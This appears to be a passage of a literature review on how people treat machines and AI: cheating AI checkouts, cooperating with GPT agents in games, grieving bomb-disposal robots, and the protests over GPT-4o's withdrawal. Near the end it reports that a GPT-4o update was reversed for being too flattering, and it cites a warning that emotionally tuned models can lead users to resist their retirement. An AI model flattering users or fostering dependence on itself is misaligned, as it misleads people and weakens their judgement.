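Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked 128 Americans to imagine a restaurant bill that was too low. Their intention not to take advantage of the error averaged 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7 if a waitress had brought the bill, but 4.12 if an AI system had sent it.

In a second study, 303 people imagined leaving a shop and finding that it had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90.

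| Who handled the checkout | Intention to report the error | Guilt about not reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Human cashier | 5.60 | 5.52 |
| AI | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Self-checkout machine | 4.48 | 4.83 |

People were most willing to report the error when a person had made it, although the shop lost $15.21 in all three versions. Differences in guilt statistically accounted for much of the gap between the human and the machines, but not for the gap between the AI and the self-checkout machine, where the difference in guilt could have been due to chance.

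In a third study, of 147 people, those who saw AI as more human-like were more willing to report an error by an AI checkout. The relation was weak, explaining about 4.5% of the variation in willingness. Giroux and colleagues recommend that shops make their machines seem more human, but their results suggest this would help only a little.

These participants reported what they would do in an imagined shop, so they lost no money by saying they would be honest. Guilt about not reporting an error is also closely related to the intention to report it, so the two ratings may partly measure the same thing. However, the results agree with those from the games, where participants did have money at stake.

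### Selfish, generous and fair agents

Karpus and colleagues used partners that could not talk. Language models can make promises, ask for cooperation and explain themselves, which might change how people treat them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,152 Chinese students in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. The "machine penalty" is people's usual tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans.

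The students played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner. Before each choice, the two players sent each other a free-form message and then another, making four messages in all. There were four conditions, and each student took part in one. Partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents of one of three kinds:

- Selfish agents had instructions to care only about their own payoff.
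- Cooperative agents aimed for the best joint result.
- Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own.

The agents' prompts contained no instructions to cooperate, defect or keep promises. The main results come from students who knew from the start whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

Students cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other students. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation and could have been due to chance. Compared with how they treated other students, they cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and nearly a whole one less with selfish agents. Agents that always cooperated therefore received less cooperation than fair agents, which sometimes did not cooperate.

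Although the totals for fair agents and humans were similar, students agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with one another and also broke more of those agreements. They still seem to have felt less bound by a promise to a machine.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents resemble people, who will cooperate but withdraw if others do not. They also report that cooperation was highest with fair agents, which occasionally broke promises, whereas cooperative agents kept their word and selfish agents often broke it. This does not show that a machine should break a few promises to win people over, because the pattern may mostly reflect other differences among the three types of agent. For instance, students facing fair agents expected other students to cooperate more, and this expectation was the best predictor of their own choices.

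### A partner who can answer back

Nobody met the same partner twice in these ten rounds, but Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let partners keep playing each other. They paid 234 people at two British universities to play seven Prisoner's Dilemma games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The AI, a version of GPT-5.2, remembered what had happened within a game.

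When the game is repeated, a selfish person does better by cooperating with a partner who punishes betrayal. Each player earned 30 points a round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a player who exploited a cooperator earned 37. A game lasted five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earned an expected 150 points. If a player betrayed the partner in the first round and the partner then defected for the rest of the game, the player would earn 37 points and then 17 in each of four further rounds, or 105 in all.

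Without a chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the game raised this to 84%, and talking before every round raised it to 85%. When people could talk every round, their cooperation rate was about eight percentage points higher with the AI than with a human, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. This comparison is imperfect because the games between humans took place at a different university and allowed shorter chats. The study also had no human pairs who could not talk, so it is unclear whether conversation removed a machine penalty, meaning lower cooperation with machines than with humans, or whether no such penalty existed.

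Participants seemed to follow different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With a human, 40% of them fitted "tit for tat", cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. With the AI, none did, and 40% fitted unconditional cooperation, compared with 15% with a human. But Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that the two strategies are hard to tell apart here, because nearly everyone was cooperating and a tit-for-tat player whose partner always cooperates will always cooperate too. The AI rarely defected first and punished defection for longer than people did, so participants may have found it a reliable partner and seen no reason to test it.

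### Does it matter that nobody is hurt?

People may exploit a machine because they think nobody loses anything. If they were right, exploiting it would not be unfair. On Véliz's view, for example, an algorithm that feels nothing can't mind being left with no points.

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) varied who received the machine's money. Participants chose repeatedly between a split that favoured themselves and one that was better for their partner. In some versions of the game, the partner had moved first. The table shows how often participants made the unselfish choice.

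| Partner, and who receives its money | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| A human, who keeps it | 29.9% |
| A machine; an uninvolved person receives it | 24.3% |
| A machine; its programmer receives it | 23.5% |
| A machine; participants learn nothing about the money | 14.5% |
| A machine, which keeps it | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody receives it | 9.4% |

When a person behind the machine stood to lose exactly as much, the gap shrank by roughly two thirds, to about six points. The belief that nobody is hurt therefore explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

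Dvorak and colleagues also found that people cooperated less with an algorithm even when a person received its winnings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players cooperated in 49% of decisions when ChatGPT decided for the other participant, compared with 56% when that participant decided personally. Each player made a separate choice for each case, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. When players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did toward humans, although they expected many others to let ChatGPT decide.

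People may also adopt the belief because it is convenient. Von Schenk and colleagues asked participants who had not been told where the machine's money went to guess, and 42% answered that nobody received it. Among people who only read the same instructions and had no money to gain, 18% thought so. Of 160 earlier experiments with machine partners that the researchers reviewed, 132 left participants uninformed in this way. Those studies may therefore have measured how people behave when they have an excuse to treat the machine unfairly.

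If the payroll software overpays a packer at the warehouse, he might likewise tell himself that the money came from a machine, even though he knows it came from his employer's account.

### Retaliation, detection and tools

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the results of Karpus and colleagues. They point out that a self-driving car cannot give us an angry look, but an anonymous human in a game played once could not retaliate either. Fear of retaliation matters more in repeated games, where even a selfish player has a reason to behave because the other player could stop cooperating.

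Retaliation may also have mattered in Wang and colleagues' experiment, even though partners changed each round. Manoli and colleagues found that people readily generalise from one AI to others, so some students may have treated the agents as a single opponent. A student who had seen several agents cooperate regardless of what anyone did could expect to exploit the next one safely, but could not expect this with fair agents. Wang and colleagues did not test this idea. If it is right, the advantage of fair agents should disappear when people play only one round.

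There is less support for the idea that people cheat machines because no one is watching. In Giroux and colleagues' second study, participants had already left the shop when they noticed the error. They thought the shop was about equally likely to discover it whether the checkout was a cashier, an AI or a self-checkout machine, but their guilt still differed by type of checkout.

The remaining explanation is that people see the partner as a tool. In Karpus and colleagues' version, when another person cooperates, we assume they resisted a temptation, and we feel we should resist ours in return. If a machine only does what its designers made it do, it has given up nothing for us to reciprocate. This fits the Reciprocity game, where people shared half as much in return for a partner's kindness if the partner was an AI. It also fits the finding that shoppers were more honest toward machines they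 found more human.

This explanation fits the language models less well. Students thought cooperative agents were better than humans at acting and taking responsibility, but cooperated with them less than with humans. They thought fair agents were worse than humans at feeling, but cooperated with them about as much as with humans. So seeming to have a mind is not enough to make people cooperate with a machine as much as with a human. People also respond to how the machine behaves, and perhaps to what they think other people would do.

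The tool explanation also cannot fully account for how people treated participants who used ChatGPT. If people saw ChatGPT as just a tool, they would respond to the person using it, as we do when a neighbour sends a letter by post. They did this only partly, and treated that person worse as a result.

### From bots back to people

How people behave toward a bot can affect how they treat the next human they meet. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a person. Every one of these partners was actually a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat. The participants then played ten rounds with a new, human partner.

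Participants who had started with a "bot" cooperated less with the human. After adjusting for how cooperative each participant had been in the first ten rounds, their odds of cooperating were about half as high in the first experiment (odds ratio 0.48) and about a quarter lower in the second (0.74). Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would cooperate roughly 42% of the time in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

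The smaller effect is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was another bot. The researchers changed how they paired people in the second experiment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

The researchers also measured empathy in the second experiment, before the first game began. People felt less empathy for a bot, and this explained part of the later drop in cooperation, but most of the drop remained after accounting for empathy.

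A bot's behaviour also affected how people treated others afterwards. People whose partner had cooperated or played tit for tat later cooperated more with a stranger, and whether they had thought that partner was a bot or a person made no reliable difference. In the second experiment, this benefit faded within about five rounds. Partners who always defected had the opposite effect, which grew as the next game went on. A firm that installs an uncooperative scheduling agent might therefore make its staff slightly less cooperative with one another, although a ten-round game is very different from a working week.

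### Fair dealing and solidarity

Fair dealing means keeping one's side of an arrangement and not taking more than one's share, as when someone returns a partner's cooperation or reports a billing error. It does not require a common cause, since union negotiators can keep every promise they make to an employer they are fighting. Strikers, on the other hand, can stand by one another while breaking a contract with the firm.

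The participants who cooperated with GPT-5.2 had even less need for solidarity, since cooperating earned them more money. American responders who cooperated with the AI in the Trust game did give up 60 cents, but neither they nor the AI were part of a struggle that would continue after the game. Their cooperation falls short of solidarity on Sangiovanni's account, though perhaps not on Prainsack and Buyx's looser one if the responders gave up the money to help the AI.

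Von Schenk and colleagues came closest to testing whether people will give up some of their own payoff solely to benefit a machine. When no human gained from the unselfish choice, 9% to 13% of people made it, though some of them may have been confused and others may have wanted the larger total payoff. When the unselfish choice did not increase the total payoff, only 3% to 5% made it, and the researchers attributed most of those choices to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

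These participants had known the machine for a few minutes, unlike people who become attached to a particular machine after months of living or working with it.

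## When do people take an algorithm's side?

American bomb-disposal teams use small remote-controlled robots to inspect and disarm explosives, so that an explosion destroys a machine instead of a person. Some teams name their robots and have held funerals for the ones they lost. The Christian Science Monitor reports that robots have received 21-gun salutes and Purple Hearts, the medal for soldiers wounded or killed by an enemy. These teams seem like the most promising place to find people who take a machine's side.

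### Bomb-disposal robots

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 bomb-disposal personnel. They all called the robot a tool, and one Army sergeant explained, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable." Another said he mostly felt anger and frustration toward them, because they lost radio contact or started spinning in circles. Carpenter found little evidence that the personnel felt about robots as they felt about friends or colleagues.

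Yet many of the same people called a robot "he" or "she" or described it as a team mascot. Others spoke of it as part of themselves, and one soldier called it "just an extension of my hands." Some said they could tell who was operating a robot from the way it moved. If a robot feels like part of its operator, the operator's sadness at losing it is not quite concern for somebody else.

Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that soldiers named robots after celebrities or their current wives and girlfriends. When a bomb destroyed one, they were first angry at losing expensive equipment, but some added "poor little guy". They said the risk of losing a robot never affected their decision to send it out. Bomb-disposal personnel learn to set their emotions aside at work, so they may understate their attachment. Carpenter worries that attachment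 could affect decisions as robots become more lifelike. But if the soldiers' account is accurate, they were willing to sacrifice the robots even though they grieved for them.

### Gertz on solidarity with robots

In *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, the philosopher Nolen Gertz points to soldiers who name and protect robots and even risk their lives to save them. *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"* (Juchniewicz, 2024) explains how Gertz came to call this solidarity.

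Gertz draws on the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who holds that people develop a sense of themselves through three forms of recognition by others. Love, as in a family, gives people self-confidence, and equal legal rights give them self-respect. The third form, solidarity, is esteem for what someone contributes, for example through their work. Gertz thinks soldiers can extend this esteem to a robot because it does a job that a soldier would otherwise do, which he calls functional equivalence. Soldiers also see how the military regards people in their role from how the military treats the robot. Solidarity then supports a political demand that the military respect all its members, including robots, and stop seeing them as replaceable.

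The argument applies even if the robot isn't conscious. Gertz relies on Hegel's account of how a self-conscious being first meets another, and argues that the other only has to appear conscious at that first meeting.

Juchniewicz raises four objections to Gertz's account of soldiers' solidarity with robots. A cash machine also does a person's job, but nobody would risk their life for one. Stress, loneliness or respect for equipment that keeps soldiers alive could explain the bond equally well. Solidarity in Honneth's sense builds on love and legal recognition, so it applies only to persons, and Gertz would first have to show that robots are persons. Finally, the soldiers in Gertz's account identify with the role, not the robot.

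Gertz could answer the first objection by adding shared danger to functional equivalence, since bank clerks and cash machines do not face bombs together. If functional equivalence alone were enough, Lund would be the first to side with the warehouse algorithm, which does his job, but he is much more likely to see it as a rival. Carpenter's interviews suggest another explanation for the rescues. A team leader told her that when a robot loses its connection or gets stuck, somebody may have to walk out and fetch it. An observer might mistake this for devotion, when the team just needs the robot to keep people away from the next bomb.

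Juchniewicz prefers a weaker idea called adequate regard, in which one side recognises the other and gets nothing back. A robot is vulnerable because an explosion can destroy it, and it resists because destroying it takes some violence. She thinks this is enough to move people, whether or not the robot feels anything, and she leaves open whether they are right to be moved. Her idea explains concern for a robot without requiring that the robot be a comrade. It also suggests why few people feel concern for a scoring formula, which a firm gets rid of by cancelling a licence, without anyone seeing it break.

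### Raising empathy in the laboratory

Experimenters can change how people feel about a machine in minutes, far less time than the months soldiers may spend working with a robot. In *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023), 918 people in Japan imagined that an animated agent was a colleague chatting with them in a café. In a three-minute video, the agent talked about its work, its hobby, or only the weather and the local area. The story about its work was the most relevant because the conversation was about jobs.

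Empathy rose after the story about work and fell after the other two. The increase came entirely from questions about taking the agent's point of view. Scores on questions about emotional reactions, such as feeling sorry for the agent or wanting to protect it, stayed about the same after the story about work and fell after the other two.

At the end, the agent asked to borrow money. About 80% of those who had heard about its work said they would lend it some, compared with 73% after the hobby and 70% after the weather. Only the difference between the work and weather groups was reliable. Most people said they would lend money even when the agent had told them nothing personal, but agreeing was easy because both the agent and the money were imaginary.

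Building a machine can also make people warm to it. The "IKEA effect" is people's tendency to value things more when they have assembled them. In *IKEA effect and empathy for robots* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2025), 40 people spent about 45 minutes building a dog-shaped LEGO robot, either in pairs or each building their own in the same room. On a scale from 12 to 60, average empathy for the robot rose from 34.9 to 38.4. Empathy for the other participant, usually a stranger, stayed at about 43.

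Again, people mainly became more willing to imagine the robot's point of view, and their emotional response did not reliably change. The experiment had no group that met the robot without building it, and participants watched the finished robot run for about five minutes before the second questionnaire, so some of the increase may have come from getting to know it. If building does matter, workers who help design their firm's scoring software might become a little fonder of it.

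People have also felt empathy for robots that others were harming, and stepped in to protect them, in research cited by *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024). In another experiment it cites, people who watched somebody help a damaged robot became more inclined to think it could feel. These reactions depend on a visible victim. The nearest thing to mistreating the points formula is giving it false records, as the clerk did by accident, and anyone who noticed would feel sorry for Pruitt rather than the formula.

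### The protests over GPT-4o

The largest recent case involves software without a body. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. After users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, the company restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and the protests grew larger.

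Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One user who had named the chatbot wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another complained about losing the choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), but not reliably more likely to mention grief or betrayal.

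Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted them by Wu's rules and identified 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each post could count under two headings.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
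| GPT-4o's style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public values and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |
| Other reasons | 2% |

Most of these reasons concern what users would lose, whether a relationship, a service or a say in the decision. Wu chose the headings, and none of them covers the model's own interests, but some users may still have cared about those interests. A post arguing that deleting GPT-4o wronged the model itself might have been put under social ethics, which included views about relationships between people and AI.

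Some protesters did write as if GPT-4o could die. But the plea in Lai's title is for OpenAI to spare "the only model that still feels human", so the reason is still what the model offers people. In one of the more selfless posts, the writer made an excuse, in Strawson's sense, for GPT-4o's rival, asking others not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy."

The protesters also showed something like solidarity with one another. They shared petitions and pressed for a common goal, and few wrote mainly about switching to another service. They campaigned for GPT-4o, but it had no part in the campaign beyond the replies it had given them, so it was not a partner in Sangiovanni's sense.

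A company's design choices can also produce such loyalty, sometimes unintentionally. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and it later presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The strength of the protest is therefore good evidence that many users felt a loss, but not that GPT-4o needed defending.

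In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. The software that made the switch was itself a decision-making algorithm. About 8% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about such interventions, and users often complained in them that the model had become more rigid or less capable. People devoted to one algorithm could still object when another made decisions for them.

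### Which AIs people would rather not harm

The protests can't show which of GPT-4o's qualities mattered, because users experienced them all at once. Ladak and colleagues tested such qualities separately in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. They showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which one in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a being. Unless noted, it compares having the feature "to a great extent" with having it "not at all".

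| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +24 |
| Expresses emotions | +22 |
| Recognises emotions | +18 |
| Cooperates with humans | +18 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | +16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12 |
| Communicates in human language | +11 |
| Acts autonomously | +11 |
| Runs a complex program | +9 |
| Very intelligent, compared with somewhat | +8 |
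| Works for a business, compared with offering companionship | −10 |

Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and extend concern only to those that seem well disposed toward humans. That would fit the students who cooperated more with fair AI agents than with selfish ones. But participants in Ladak's study had to pick one AI from every pair, even if they thought it was never wrong to harm software, so the results rank AIs without showing how much anyone cares about them.

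The warehouse's points formula would score low on these features because it has no body, language or emotions, and it works for a business. The AI agent has language, intelligence and some autonomy, but those features had fairly small effects. It would gain more if staff saw it make moral judgments, for instance by refusing to list anyone for being in hospital. List also treats moral judgment as a requirement for a machine to bear responsibility. Philosophers can separate whether a machine can be responsible from whether it deserves protection, but people seem to treat evidence that it can be responsible as a reason to protect it.

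Feelings may matter less for solidarity than we expect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults estimated the chance that some AI system has experiences such as perceiving or feeling pain. They answered in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, so their views may have changed since.

| Median estimate that such an AI exists | AI researchers | Public |
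|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how people should treat an AI if they were confident it had experiences. Strong majorities of both groups thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. Fewer wanted it to have protections, and support was lowest for giving it autonomy, civil rights or a claim to computing resources. Respondents were much less willing to protect such AIs than animals or the environment, and about as willing to protect them as businesses. They were divided over whether to protect an AI's welfare for its own sake. So even if people became convinced that the warehouse agent could suffer, many might be more inclined to hold it accountable for Pruitt's dismissal than to protect it.

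Companies already disagree about whether to study AI welfare. Dreksler and colleagues note that Anthropic has begun to assess possible welfare concerns about its AI, while Microsoft's head of AI has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous."

### From one machine to algorithms that decide

Staff usually meet a dismissal algorithm as a score or a letter. It has no face or voice, has never helped them through a bad night, and doesn't visibly need anything. A firm could change most of this. If the warehouse agent had chatted with the packer on every night shift for two years, remembered her children's names and told her about its work, her offer of a day's pay to keep it would be much easier to understand.

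Whether people took an agent's side would still depend on whether it helped or threatened them. A bomb-disposal robot takes a risk that would otherwise fall on a soldier, and GPT-4o comforted the people who later defended it. An agent that chooses whom to dismiss threatens the staff's jobs. The packer might miss their conversations and still want somebody else to choose whom to dismiss, or feel betrayed that her companion had been scoring her all along. None of these studies gave people a long friendship with a machine that also had power over their jobs, so we don't know whether attachment would outweigh fear or resentment.

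Affection for one machine also doesn't seem to spread to others, though Manoli and colleagues found that one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of AIs in general. Many of GPT-4o's admirers disliked the model that replaced it, and the soldiers were attached to the robots they worked with. Solidarity with algorithms as decision-makers would have to include algorithms that had done nothing for the person, and neither group showed this.

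People have ordinary reasons to defend a decision-making algorithm. A packer with a high score might argue for keeping the points formula because she thinks Lund has favourites, or because it protects her job. She would be taking the formula's side, perhaps straining her friendship with Pruitt. But if the firm replaced it with another formula that ranked her just as high and applied the same rule to everyone, she would have no reason to protest.
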